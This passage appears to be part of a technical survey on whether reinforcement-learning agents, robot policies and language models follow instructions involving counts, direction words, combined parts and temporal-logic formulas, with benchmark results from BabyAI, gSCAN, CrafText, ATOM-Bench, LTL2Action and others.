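The BabyAI levels with "twice" and "thrice" test whether an agent trained by reinforcement learning can remember a count. One instruction, for example, is to go to the blue box twice before going to the yellow key. When the agent reaches the box, the game moves the objects, so the agent has to find the box again and remember that it has already been there once. The Aware agent from van der Meer and colleagues, which was trained to name its current target, succeeded in 81% of episodes, ten percentage points more than the ordinary agent. It ran out of time less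 than half as often, but it went to the next object too early in 10% of episodes, about as often as the ordinary agent. The gain therefore came from finishing in time, and there was no sign that the agent counted better. The levels also don't test "exactly", since an extra visit to the box seems only to use up time.

### Numbers outside the training data

In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained nine policies on 50 demonstrations of each of ten real-robot tasks, three of which involve repeating an action. They then tested the policies on those three tasks with numbers of repetitions that the demonstrations had not included. Each figure is a success rate over 15 attempts.

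| Task | Trained numbers | π0.5 | New numbers | π0.5 | Best of the nine policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shake pepper | 1, 2, 3 | 0.33 | 4, 5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Lift a bowl | 1, 3 | 0.40 | 2, 4, 5 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Press a button | 1, 3 | 0.27 | 2, 4, 5 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The first two tests also changed the colour of the plate or bowl, but that doesn't seem to be the main problem, because π0.5 put bread on a plate of a new colour in 93% of attempts.

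The button scores are close to the best a policy without memory could achieve. If the trained numbers were equally common, that limit would be about 0.18 for them and about 0.10 for the new numbers. π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 15 attempts with trained numbers and 1 of 15 with new ones. It acts only on its current observation, so it would probably have failed most of these tests even if it had understood every number word. Running the same tests on a robot with memory would show more clearly whether the number was the problem.

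Whether an agent can go beyond its trained numbers also depends on how it keeps the count. If it learns separate memories for "one press done", "two done" and "three done", it has nothing to represent a fourth. If it instead stores how many presses remain and subtracts one each time, a new number needs only the right starting value. *Modelling the development of counting with memory-augmented neural networks* (2021) built a rule of this kind into an agent in advance. A small network first learned to step from each number to the next, up to 15. That network was then frozen, and the agent trained by reinforcement learning on "give-$N$", a task psychologists use with children, in which the learner has to hand over a requested number of items.

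## Direction words: compass points, left and right

Unlike "north", "left" can refer to a different direction each time an agent turns. This difference doesn't arise for agents that see their world as a map with north at the top, and one such agent, trained with rewards, completed about 90% of its navigation commands. In a 2025 navigation test, the best model succeeded less than a quarter of the time when instructions gave directions from another object's viewpoint.

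An agent that ends up in the wrong place may have gone to the wrong landmark, or to the wrong side of the correct one. Few experiments report these two errors separately, though several give enough detail to work out which error the agent made.

### Three frames of reference

A frame of reference is the set of axes that gives a direction word its meaning. "North of the car" uses the map's axes, so the direction stays the same when the agent or the car turns. "Left of the car" can use the agent's frame, where left depends on the way the agent is facing. "The car's left" uses the car's own frame and means the left of someone sitting in it. An object needs a front to have a left of its own, so a lake doesn't have one.

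Let the first coordinate count steps east and the second steps north. For anything that faces in the direction $h = (h_x, h_y)$, one step to its left is

$$L(h) = (-h_y,\; h_x).$$

The direction to the left of a heading $(x, y)$ is $L(x, y) = (-y, x)$. For an agent facing north, $(0, 1)$, left is $(-1, 0)$, one step west. Suppose a car at $(0, 0)$ faces south and an agent at $(0, -3)$ faces north, towards the car's bonnet. The car's own left is $L(0, -1) = (1, 0)$. From the agent's viewpoint, that cell is to the right of the car, and the cell to the left of the car is $(-1, 0)$.

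The agent then turns on the spot while the car stays where it is. The table shows which cell one step from the car each phrase refers to.

| Agent faces | "West of the car" | "Left of the car", agent's frame | "Left of the car", car's frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| East | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| South | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| West | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

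English speakers rarely say which frame of reference they are using. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, gives the example of a picture in which a bag is to the left of a man from the camera's viewpoint but to his right from his own. Both descriptions are correct, so whoever writes a checker has to choose one, just as they must choose one reading each of "until" and "or".

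### A map that never turns

The choice doesn't arise in CrafText, because the game shows the world from above with north at the top, and the picture doesn't rotate when the character does. The checker for placing one object relative to another accepts four sides: left, right, top and bottom. Only the first row of the table applies to such a game, and in that row "west" and "left" mean the same cell. CrafText's paraphrases can therefore swap the two words. They also swap "above" and "north", so "four blocks above the stone" becomes "four spots to the north of the boulder".

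An agent trained on these sentences would probably learn to treat "west" and "left" as synonyms. If it then had to move using a first-person view, with its heading equally likely to be any of the four compass directions, going left would take it west only a quarter of the time. Facing south, it would go east instead. To follow "west" it would need a compass, a familiar landmark or a running record of its own turns, none of which it needed in the map game.

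One passage in the benchmark's appendix breaks even the map convention. Volovikova and colleagues explain their reworded test set with a training task to place a stone to the left of a furnace. The reworded task is to place it "one block north of it", but north is on the left only for someone facing east. The goal is supposed to be unchanged, so the checker would still require the stone to be on the left. An agent that followed the new instruction would fail, while one that ignored "north" and repeated its training would pass. This is probably a slip in the explanation, because the sample instructions for the same kind of goal say "left" or "west" throughout.

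Other samples are hard to follow for different reasons. In one, the agent must shift "a rock bearing the vicinity of the kiln" leftwards by one unit. The most natural reading is that the rock is already near the furnace, so the landmark for "leftwards" is the rock's old position. In "Two steps to the left of the lake", it is unclear which shore square to count from. In the benchmark's opening illustration, the agent must go to the northernmost lake, which it can't identify until it has seen the others.

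The agents' Localization scores, at most 0.35, don't show how much of the failure comes from direction words, and Volovikova and colleagues don't break them down by side. An agent that found the furnace and always put the stone on the same side would pass a quarter of the tasks if the four sides were equally common. It could do better by putting a stone on each side in turn, because the episode ends in success as soon as one stone is in the right place and the instruction doesn't forbid the others. It is unknown whether any agent learned to do this.

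A cleaner test would give the agent one stone and one furnace, and run the same world four times, once each with "left", "right", "above" and "below". A stone placed on the wrong side of the furnace would count as a direction error, and a stone placed nowhere near it as a failure to find or reach the furnace.

### Adding an offset to a landmark

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2018), in *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World*, built an agent that handles the landmark and the direction in separate steps. The agent moves through a small maze seen from above and is always at the centre of the picture. It learns from reward to follow commands to go to an object, to a place near one, or to a place between two. It also learns to answer questions about the scene, using correct answers given during training.

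For each important word, the network produces a map of scores over the squares. The map for "apple" peaks where the apple is, and the map for "northwest" peaks one step northwest of the centre. The network combines them by convolution:

$$(f * g)(p) = \sum_{q} f(q)\, g(p - q).$$

If $f$ is 1 at the apple's position and 0 elsewhere, and $g$ is 1 at the offset for "northwest" and 0 elsewhere, the result is 1 only at the sum of the position and the offset. If the apple is at $(3,2)$ relative to the agent and the offset is $(-1,1)$, the agent attends to $(2,3)$. In principle, a researcher can look at both maps after a failure and see which was wrong.

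The agent completed 90.5% of its navigation commands. In another run, Yu and colleagues kept half of the word pairs out of training, so the agent might be trained on commands with "east" and commands with "avocado" but none with both. It still completed 84.3% of commands containing the excluded pairs.

Answering the questions was easier than navigating. All four comparison networks answered more than 70% of them correctly, including two that hardly learned to navigate. Yu and colleagues suggest that a correct answer is a much stronger training signal than a reward, and that navigation also requires the agent to learn how to move. *Robust and Interpretable Grounding of Spatial References with Relation Networks* (2020), which uses phrases such as "to the bottom left of" on similar maps, likewise describes reinforcement learning as the harder setting because its feedback is sparse and weak.

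The method depends on the fixed view, because "northwest" can be one constant offset only if the picture never rotates. Yu and colleagues add that the convolution would fail in a 3D world, where perspective makes a step north cover a different number of pixels near the agent than far from it.

### gSCAN: knowing where the target is but not how to get there

The best-known test of an unfamiliar direction is part of gSCAN, a benchmark that Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*. gSCAN uses supervised learning, in which a network learns to copy recorded action sequences. The network reads a command such as "walk to the red circle" and a description of a small grid, then writes out the whole list of actions, which can include walking one square, turning left and turning right. The training examples include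 targets in every direction from the agent except southwest.

The baseline network got 97.7% of ordinary test commands exactly right and 0% of those with a target to the southwest. Its attention was on the correct square, so it had found the target. It reached the correct row or column 63% of the time, but typically walked all the way west or all the way south and never made the second turn. The Transformer in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) also scored 0% on southwest targets, although it solved most of the benchmark's other tests almost perfectly.

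These commands name an object and contain no direction word. The direction depends on where the object is, so the network's difficulty is in producing the route. This is partly because agents in gSCAN always start facing east. Going south and then west takes two right turns, with walking after each, and going west and then south takes three left turns. The training sequences contain neither pattern.

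In *Recursive Decoding*, Setzler, Howland and Phillips (2022) had the network choose one action at a time and showed it the updated grid after each action. Once the agent has walked far enough west, its target lies straight to the south, which is a familiar situation.

| Training | Southwest targets, exact match |
| --- | --- |
| Whole route at once, random starting direction | 0.3% |
| One action at a time, always starting east | 3.1% |
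| One action at a time, random starting direction | 43.6% |

The exact-match score is too strict because it counts a correct route as wrong if it differs from the recorded one. On plain walking commands, the last version reached the target 86% of the time. With a random starting direction, the same list of turns can lead northeast or southwest, so the network can no longer link each list with one direction on the map.

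A reinforcement-learning agent sees the world again after every action, so the 0% is a poor prediction of how it would do. The figure better fits a language model that writes a complete route before the first step.

*Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation* (2022) uses one module to plan the route, in map terms such as "North" or agent terms such as "turn left", depending on the command. A second module then explicitly converts the whole plan into agent terms. For an agent facing east, "South, West" becomes a right turn, a step, a right turn and a step.

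### Direction words between objects

Qiu and colleagues added commands that do contain direction words, such as walking to "a blue square north of a red circle". They excluded some targets from training based on what they were, and others based on their position. The figures are the percentages of action sequences that were exactly correct.

| Kept out of training | Recurrent baseline | Transformer | Transformer without cross-modal attention |
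| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 86.5 | 94.7 | 92.7 |
| yellow squares as the named target | 5.5 | 49.6 | 10.8 |
| targets north of the landmark | 81.4 | 59.3 | 86.3 |
| targets southwest of the landmark | 81.8 | 49.5 | 87.1 |

Cross-modal attention lets the words and the grid influence each other while the network encodes them. Without it, the Transformer did slightly worse on familiar commands and far better on the new directions. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the full model fits the training set too closely.

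The recurrent baseline and the reduced Transformer had much more trouble with a new kind of target than with a new direction. But this result may overstate how well they handled new directions. In the published example, the wrong blue square is beside a magenta circle and the correct one is beside the red circle, so a network could choose correctly by matching the pair of objects, without reading the direction word.

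ReaSCAN (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2021), a successor to gSCAN, has more carefully chosen wrong answers but no words for left, right or the compass points. Its relations are "in the same row as", "in the same column as", "inside of", and having the same colour, shape or size. "In the same row as" requires the agent to find a landmark but never to choose a side of it, so a high score is not evidence that the agent understands direction words.

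ReaSCAN shows how much the choice of the other objects in the grid matters. On commands with two such relations, a recurrent network was right 52.8% of the time when those objects matched part of the description, and 89.8% when they were random. A network that represents the grid as a graph of objects was right 96.9% and 98.0% of the time, respectively.

### Prepositions in a 3D room

Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025), in *Human-like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments*, used rewards to train agents in a simulated room that each agent saw from its own position. Each episode had four groups of objects, and the agent had to walk to the one described. Some agents learned eight determiners, such as "few" and "those". Others learned eight prepositions: "above", "below", "in front of", "behind", "beside", "on", "between" and "among". Neither group learned "left"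 or "right". Training stopped when the agent succeeded in at least 80% of 1,000 episodes.

| Words and order of training | Episodes needed | Success on held-out combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight determiners at once | 0.87 million | 77.5% |
| Eight prepositions at once | not reached after 3.5 million | 24.8% |
| Four prepositions, then eight | 2.87 million | 76.1% |
| Two prepositions, then four, then eight | 2.18 million | 76.4% |

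This may not mean that spatial relations are harder, because the preposition agent had many more instructions to learn. There were 160 training instructions with determiners and 4,800 with prepositions, because a preposition needs two objects. The determiner agent had about 5,400 episodes per instruction, while the preposition agent that failed had about 730. Lin and colleagues estimate that, at the determiner agent's rate, the prepositions would have taken about 21 million episodes.

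The agent chooses among four answers: the correct one, one with the right objects in the wrong arrangement, one with the right arrangement of other objects, and a random one. An agent that recognised the colours and shapes but ignored the preposition would usually be left with two candidates and would succeed about half of the time. The agent that failed scored 24.8%, which is chance level. It had not learned to find the objects either, so its score is no evidence about "behind" or "above" in particular.

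The agent receives each word as a separate code in a fixed position, so it can't have misread the sentence. Starting with two prepositions more likely helped because the agents could learn colours, shapes and walking while there were fewer instructions to tell apart. They then reached 80%, which they could not have done by ignoring the preposition.

The frames of reference remain vague. A cube or a capsule has no front, so "in front of the cube" must be relative to the room or a viewer. The room never changes and contains a door, a window and a motionless man, so an agent can learn directions by using them as fixed landmarks.

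### Taking another viewpoint

Some of the navigation instructions that Yang and colleagues collected require the agent to change its frame of reference. In one, which begins "Imagine you are the television in front of you", the agent must move to the television's front-left. A television facing the agent has its left on the agent's right, like the car in the example above. The agent has to remember the television's viewpoint after starting to move.

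GPT-5 succeeded on 12.6% of these instructions, compared with 11.6% for a program that picked its actions at random in the proportions found in the benchmark. The navigation models NaVid and SNav reached 22.7% and 23.7%. When Yang and colleagues questioned GPT-5 about episodes it had failed, it sometimes described the change of viewpoint correctly, although its movements had contradicted the description. In those cases it could interpret the direction correctly, at least when questioned.

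The same benchmark has instructions that consist almost entirely of turns and distances, such as turning left 90° and going 5 metres. Directions are relative to the agent, and there are hardly any landmarks. Each turning action covers 30° and each step 0.25 metres, so a left turn of 90° takes three actions and 5 metres takes twenty. GPT-5 succeeded on 3.0% of these instructions and SNav on 12.4%, with a final error of at most 1 metre allowed instead of 2. Knowing what "left" means is plainly not enough to follow them, and losing count of the steps is one likely cause of failure.

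*Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026) uses a text-only test, with no landmarks or walking. It describes particles that move and turn on a grid, then asks a language model for one particle's final position or orientation, either in absolute terms or relative to another particle. Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered 26.1% of the questions correctly before training and did worse on the relative ones. Reinforcement learning with a reward for exactly correct answers raised accuracy to between 49.9% and 56.7%, depending on the training set, with gains on every type of question.

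In this test, "relative" can refer to a difference in map coordinates rather than a change of frame. In the published example, particle P1 ends at $(-0.5, 2.5)$, and P2 ends at $(4.5, 1.5)$ facing west. The expected answer for P1's location relative to P2 is $(-5, 1)$, found by subtracting P2's coordinates from P1's. From P2's viewpoint, P1 would be five steps ahead and one to the right. Questions about relative location can be answered without working out what is on a particle's left, so a model that improves on them may still confuse the car's left with its own.

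## When each part is understood and the combination still fails

An agent that fails at "pick up exactly two red cubes" may be unable to count, unable to find red cubes, or able to do both but not together. Current robot policies often fail in the third way. In one 2026 experiment, three vision-language-action models succeeded in at least 97% of attempts at combinations they had practised, but in fewer than 9% of attempts at new combinations of the same parts.

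### Scoring a combination only where the parts succeed

To separate weak parts from weak combination, a tester can give the agent each part alone, then score the combined instruction only if the agent solved every part. Liu and colleagues call this conditional composition success. Let $P$ be the set of combined instructions whose parts the model all solves alone, and $C$ the set of combined instructions that it solves. Then

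$$\text{conditional score} = \frac{|C \cap P|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{overall accuracy} = \frac{|C|}{\text{all combined instructions}}.$$

The two can rank models in opposite ways. Here are made-up results for 100 combined instructions:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All parts right, combination right | 72 | 40 |
| All parts right, combination wrong | 18 | 0 |
| Some part wrong, combination right | 3 | 25 |
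| Some part wrong, combination wrong | 7 | 35 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Conditional score | 72/90 = 0.80 | 40/40 = 1.00 |

Model A needs practice at combining the parts, while model B needs to learn the parts themselves. B's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only 40 cases, probably the easier ones. Even with no failures in 40 cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 7%.

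A score below 1 also doesn't necessarily mean that combining the parts is hard. A robot that succeeds at each of two parts 90% of the time, with independent failures, will succeed at both about 81% of the time even if combining them adds no difficulty.

### Four language models on fixed robot decisions

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, *One Word, Different Action*, starts from 85 situations that they recorded and checked with a real robot. Each situation fixes the physical state and a list of possible actions, so only one decision is correct. The model chooses objects in 21 situations and a sequence of actions in the other 64.

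The instructions use four operators: inhibition ("do not inspect object_3"), exclusion from a set, number and ordering. They are grouped into families of four related wordings. There are 988 families (3,952 instructions) with one operator and 102 families (408 instructions) with two or three. Four language models answered in text, and an answer counted only if it matched the correct decision exactly.

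| Model | One operator | Combined | Conditional score | Rewording | Changed task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5 | 0.994 | 0.949 | 0.818 | 0.961 | 0.843 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.844 | 0.645 | 1.000 | 0.657 | 0.471 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.978 | 0.836 | 0.610 | 0.755 | 0.696 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.878 | 0.828 | 0.929 | 0.814 | 0.667 |

Qwen resembles model B. Its conditional score of 1.000 means that whenever it solved all the parts, it solved the combination too, so every combination it failed contained a part that it also failed alone. Its overall accuracy still counts those failures, and they are concentrated in two types of instruction:

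| Operators combined | GLM-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusion and inhibition | 0.925 | 0.050 | 0.763 | 0.963 |
| Exclusion and number | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.963 | 0.975 |
| Inhibition and number | 0.911 | 0.905 | 0.917 | 0.929 |
| All three | 1.000 | 0.338 | 0.613 | 0.338 |

The published examples suggest how Qwen could fail exclusion in one type and score perfectly in another. An instruction with a number lists the correct objects, as in "exactly the following 2 objects: object_3 and object_4, excluding object_2", so a model can copy the list and ignore "excluding". "Inspect all listed objects excluding object_2; do not inspect object_3" lists only the objects to leave out, so the model has to work out which ones remain.

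Liu and colleagues use "decision invariance" for keeping a correct decision when the instruction is reworded, and "decision sensitivity" for correctly updating it when the task changes. The last two columns of the results table show that sensitivity is lower than invariance for all four models, by 6 to 19 percentage points. The models may have overlooked the changed word, or the changed instructions may be harder. To tell whether they overlooked it, one would need to count how many of the wrong answers repeat the first answer.

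All eight figures in those columns correspond to whole numbers of families out of 102, so they probably describe the combined instructions alone. If so, the gap is not evidence about order words.

GLM-5's conditional score is 0.818, down from 0.949, even though it solved nearly every single-operator instruction and the condition should therefore exclude few cases. The score probably falls because 0.949 is a share of instructions and 0.818 is a share of families. GLM-5 got 21 of the 408 combined instructions wrong. If a family counts as solved only when all four of its instructions are right, between 16 and 21 of the 102 families fail, which leaves 79–84% solved. Counted the same way, GLM-5 solved at least 97% of the single-operator families. Combining operators therefore does lower its success rate, but the difference between 0.949 and 0.818 doesn't measure by how much.

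The benchmark leaves out most of what a robot has to do. The models read labels such as "object_3" and never had to see, move or remember anything. No combination includes ordering. Liu and colleagues don't report how many families, out of a possible 102, met the condition for each model.

### Robots that know the parts

In *ATOM-Bench*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five robot policies on single-part tasks, such as "pick up exactly two blocks", "place all non-red objects into the basket" and pouring beans. They then tested the policies on two real robots, with 12 new combinations on each, such as "pick up exactly two red cubes". On the single-arm robot, one of the policies, π0.5, succeeded in 94.3% of attempts at tasks that tested one kind of wording, 46.2% at tasks that tested one kind of movement, and 15.8% at the combinations.

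To estimate how much of this was due to combining, Wu and colleagues compare two progress scores, which give credit for partly finished tasks. If $A$ is the average score on the parts alone and $S$ the score on the combination, the share of the failure they attribute to combining is

$$\frac{\max(0,\, A - S)}{1 - S}.$$

For π0.5 on the single-arm robot, this share averages 73.7%. But $A$ is an average over the parts, so it can hide a weak one. Suppose a task involves a drawer, a colour, a position and a simple pick-and-place, and the policy scores 0.1 on the drawer and 1 on everything else. Then $A$ is 0.775. If the robot must open the drawer before it can do anything else, $S$ is about 0.1, and the formula attributes 75% of the failure to combining, even though the drawer accounts for all of it. Drawers and lids were in fact the hardest part, with an average success rate of 9% across the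 policies. Scoring only the combinations whose parts all succeed would avoid this error.

### Which combinations the training has to include

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, designed the training set to rule out poorly learned parts as an explanation for failure. Their simulated robot puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. Every object, container and button appears in training, and the tests use combinations that don't.

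A policy trained on only four tasks, each with a different object, container and button, had a 0.4% success rate on new combinations. Wang and colleagues then gave this policy one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, and its success rate on the 60 tasks outside the original four rose to 54.7%. This isn't generalisation, because the policy had now seen demonstrations of those 60 tasks. But a policy trained from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations did much worse, which indicates that the first policy already had the skills and lacked the link from instruction to skill.

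A set of 16 tasks was enough for real generalisation. It reached 78.2% on the other 48 tasks, against 78.6% for a policy trained on all 64. The 16 tasks contain every pair of values: each object with each container, each object with each button and each container with each button. There are 48 such pairs and a task contains three, so no smaller set could cover them all. One way to build such a set is to number the values from 0 to 3 and let the object and the container determine the button:

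$$\text{button} = (\text{object} + \text{container}) \bmod 4.$$

For training sets of the same size, held-out tasks also tended to succeed more often when more of their three pairs appeared in training.

Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the extra loss for new combinations. One term measures how much the combinations of parts differ between training and testing, from 0 to 2. If the test covers all 64 tasks equally, this term is 1.875 for the four-task set and 1.5 for the 16-task set. The bound hardly distinguishes the four-task set, which fails, from the 16-task set, which works, so the evidence for covering pairs comes from the experiments.

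Pairs matter most when one part of the instruction constrains another. In a second task, the robot puts two objects into different containers, but the instruction names only the second container. The robot has to avoid that container when it places the first object. A policy that received only the current part of the instruction couldn't know which container to avoid. A policy that received the whole instruction put the first object in the wrong container much less often on new combinations, after training on every pairing of first object and second container.

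These policies received their instructions as codes rather than sentences and had no earlier robot training. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in pretrained vision-language-action (VLA) models. They fine-tuned three models to pick up cubes of four colours and put each on the plate of its own colour, then tested them on the 12 pairs in which the cube and plate colours differed. With ordinary full fine-tuning, the models succeeded in 98.8–100% of attempts at the matching pairs and 1.1–8.4% at the mixed ones. When the task also included a button press, success on new combinations was at most 1.1%.

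On a real robot, π0.5 correctly picked up the blue cube but put it on the blue plate instead of the green one. The demonstrations fit the rule "use the plate that matches the cube" as well as they fit the instructions, so training on them doesn't penalise a policy that ignores the second colour.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, CRAFT, pairs a recorded image with an instruction for a combination that nobody demonstrated. No recording shows the right movement for that pair, so CRAFT takes the movement and the scene description from another recording of the required skill. This trains the model to recognise from the new instruction which skill comes next. Success on new two-part combinations rose to 64.3–84.2%, and on three-part ones to 31.9–62.6%. On the real robot, successes rose from 9 to 43 out of 60 attempts. The tests never changed the order of the steps, so the method is untested on instructions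 that differ in order.

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) measures reaching and grasping separately. The VLA model SmolVLA was trained to pick up each object in three of five regions of the table. It always reached the instructed object in those regions but seldom did in the other two, while its ability to grasp something declined less.

### Joining known skills into new sequences

*Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tries to make a policy join steps without a planner. Suppose one recording runs from situation $s$ to situation $w$ and another from $w$ to $g$, but none runs from $s$ to $g$. The method trains the network to encode each situation similarly to later situations in the same recording, and each instruction similarly to the final image it describes. The encodings of $w$ and $g$ then end up close together, so an instruction to reach $g$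 should first send the robot towards $w$.

They trained on more than 50,000 recordings and tested a real arm on combinations of steps that those recordings didn't include:

| New tasks | With the added training | Best comparison policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several similar steps, in any order | 88.9% | 30.0% |
| Several items under a general name, such as "the food items" | 83.3% | 43.3% |
| Steps that depend on earlier ones | 60.0% | 33.3% |

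An otherwise equivalent policy without the added training failed every attempt at the six tasks in the last two rows. But each task had only five to ten attempts, and only three tasks involved a set order. In one, the robot had to open a drawer and then take out a mushroom, which is impossible in reverse. In another, it had to put corn on a plate "and then" sushi in a pot, and the instruction named the steps in the order the robot had to do them. Nobody tested the reverse order, so the robot may have learned to complete several steps without learning what "then" means.

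Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, trained a policy on some complete sequences and held out others. The policy succeeded on 40.0% of the sequences it was trained on but on only 7.7% of recombined sequences.

They then removed the language problem. Their simulator gave a policy one familiar instruction at a time, in the right order, and switched to the next at the right moment. The policy had practised only single skills, and it still completed just 2.6% of 380 two-step episodes. These counts follow from the published rates:

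| Version | First step done | Second step also done | Second step, given the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-skill training | 133 | 10 | 7.5% |
| Random changes to the starting positions in training | 128 | 16 | 12.5% |
| Arm returned to its usual pose between steps | 121 | 36 | 29.8% |
| Training from positions late in other recordings | 173 | 69 | 39.9% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call the start state gap. In training, each skill began from a standard position, but in a sequence it begins wherever the previous skill left the arm and the objects. Returning the arm to its usual pose recovered much of the loss. The gap explains only part of the failure, though. The policy completed the first step in only 35% of episodes, so even a perfect second step could not have raised its success rate above 35%.

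On a real robot, how the instruction was given mattered more. On sequences unlike those in training, a policy that received the whole instruction at once made about 5% of the possible progress, even after fine-tuning on other complete sequences, while a policy that received the steps one at a time made 77%.

π0.5 made a similar error on the joined instruction it failed in *APT*. The robot succeeded at each job alone more than 80% of the time, but when the jobs were joined, it typically kept doing the first and tried to put every object into the storage box.

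## Giving the agent a formal task instead of a sentence

An agent that receives a logical formula instead of a sentence can't misread the sentence, so its remaining errors have other causes. In simple simulated worlds, the best recent agents of this kind satisfy most formulas for order, alternatives and prohibitions in more than 90% of episodes. They still fail when reaching one subgoal spoils a later one, and when many facts can be true at once. Somebody also has to translate the sentence into the right formula, and language models often get that wrong.

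### Rewriting the formula after every event

LTL2Action, the 2021 method of Vaezipoor and colleagues, gives the agent a formula and rewrites it at every step, so that only the unfinished part remains. This rewriting is called LTL progression. It needs one rule for each kind of formula:

| Formula | What it becomes after a step |
| --- | --- |
| event $a$ | true if $a$ happened at this step, otherwise false |
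| $\lnot\varphi$ | the opposite of what $\varphi$ becomes |
| $\varphi \land \psi$ | what $\varphi$ becomes, and what $\psi$ becomes |
| $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ | what $\psi$ becomes, or else what $\varphi$ becomes together with $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ |
| $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ | what $\varphi$ becomes, or else $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ |

The rule for "$\varphi$ until $\psi$" has two cases. Either $\psi$ holds now and nothing remains to do, or $\varphi$ holds now and the whole requirement carries over to the next step.

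The strict reading of "craft a sword before collecting two stones" is $(\lnot b\,\mathsf{U}\,a) \land \mathsf{F}b$, where $a$ is crafting the sword and $b$ is collecting the second stone.

| At this step | $\lnot b\,\mathsf{U}\,a$ becomes | $\mathsf{F}b$ becomes | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither event | false, or (true and $\lnot b\,\mathsf{U}\,a$) | $\mathsf{F}b$ | the same formula |
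| $a$ | true | $\mathsf{F}b$ | $\mathsf{F}b$ |
| $b$ | false, or (false and $\lnot b\,\mathsf{U}\,a$) | true | false |

While the agent gathers wood and places a table, the formula stays the same. When it crafts the sword, $\mathsf{F}b$ is left, which just means "collect two stones". The second stone turns that into "true". If the second stone comes first, the whole formula becomes "false" and no later event can change it. (If both events happened at the same step, the formula would become "true", although few people would call that "before".)

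LTL2Action's reward depends only on the current state, the agent's action and the part of the formula still to be satisfied, so the agent doesn't have to remember the history. The reward is 1 when the formula becomes "true" and −1 when it becomes "false".

Progression can show that the agent broke a prohibition but not that it kept one. Under "craft a sword and never collect two stones", only $\mathsf{G}\lnot b$ remains once the agent has crafted the sword. This formula can become "false" but never "true", so the agent can receive $-1$ but never $1$. To work around this, Vaezipoor and colleagues suggest giving the reward after a very large number of steps.

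### What the agent still has to learn

Vaezipoor and colleagues tested their agents in LetterWorld, a 7×7 grid in which each of 12 letters appears twice. The agent sees the whole grid and has 75 steps to visit letters as its formula requires. Some tasks only specify the order of visits, such as "C, A, B in that order, and D, A in that order". In others, the agent must also avoid certain letters, which change as it progresses.

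One agent processes the formula with a graph network that follows its structure, connecting each operator to its parts. Another uses a recurrent network that reads the formula from left to right. A recurrent agent without progression always sees the original formula, so it has to remember what it has done. A "myopic" agent learns only which letters would help or hurt at the next step. The table gives the average total reward, where 1 means success every time.

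| Agent | Order | Order, longer tasks | Avoidance | Avoidance, longer tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progression, graph network | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Progression, recurrent network | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| No progression, recurrent network | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

The longer tasks had sequences of up to 15 letters for order, compared with 5 in training, and up to 6 for avoidance, compared with 3 in training. Without progression, the recurrent agent did fairly well on order alone but badly once it also had to avoid letters. Its instructions contained no English, so keeping track of progress is difficult even when the agent doesn't have to interpret English.

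The agent also has to learn what the operators mean, much as an agent given sentences has to learn what "before" means. Vaezipoor and colleagues found that an agent learned faster if it first practised in an empty world, where it chose which event happened next and tried to satisfy each formula in as few steps as possible.

### Conditions to reach and to avoid

The other route converts the formula into a task automaton and tells the agent which events would move it to a better stage and which would ruin the task. For the sword and the stones, there are two unfinished stages:

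| Stage | Reach | Avoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No sword yet | $a$ | $b$ |
| Sword made | $b$ | nothing |

Every path through the automaton to success gives a list of such pairs, so an "or" in the formula gives several lists to choose from. DeepLTL, an earlier method by Jackermeier and Abate, chooses one using a value function, which estimates how likely the agent is to succeed with each list. The agent then receives the complete list.

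GenZ-LTL, introduced in *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025), gives the agent only the current reach-avoid pair. The agent trains on randomly chosen pairs and never sees a whole formula. GenZ-LTL treats the "avoid" part as a constraint and estimates the risk of breaking it separately, because a violation makes the task impossible to complete.

GenZ-LTL also simplifies what the agent sees. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot drives among coloured zones and has distance sensors for each colour. GenZ-LTL merges these into two sets of readings, one for the zones to reach and one for the zones to avoid. The network then receives similar input for "reach blue, avoid green" and "reach yellow, avoid magenta", so practice on one helps with the other.

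### Order, alternatives, conditions and avoidance

Four of the ZoneEnv tasks that Guo and colleagues used allow a rough comparison between types of construction. Each figure is a success rate on a formula the agent did not train on.

| Task | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green, then blue and yellow in either order | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Blue, then green, with no magenta or yellow before blue | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
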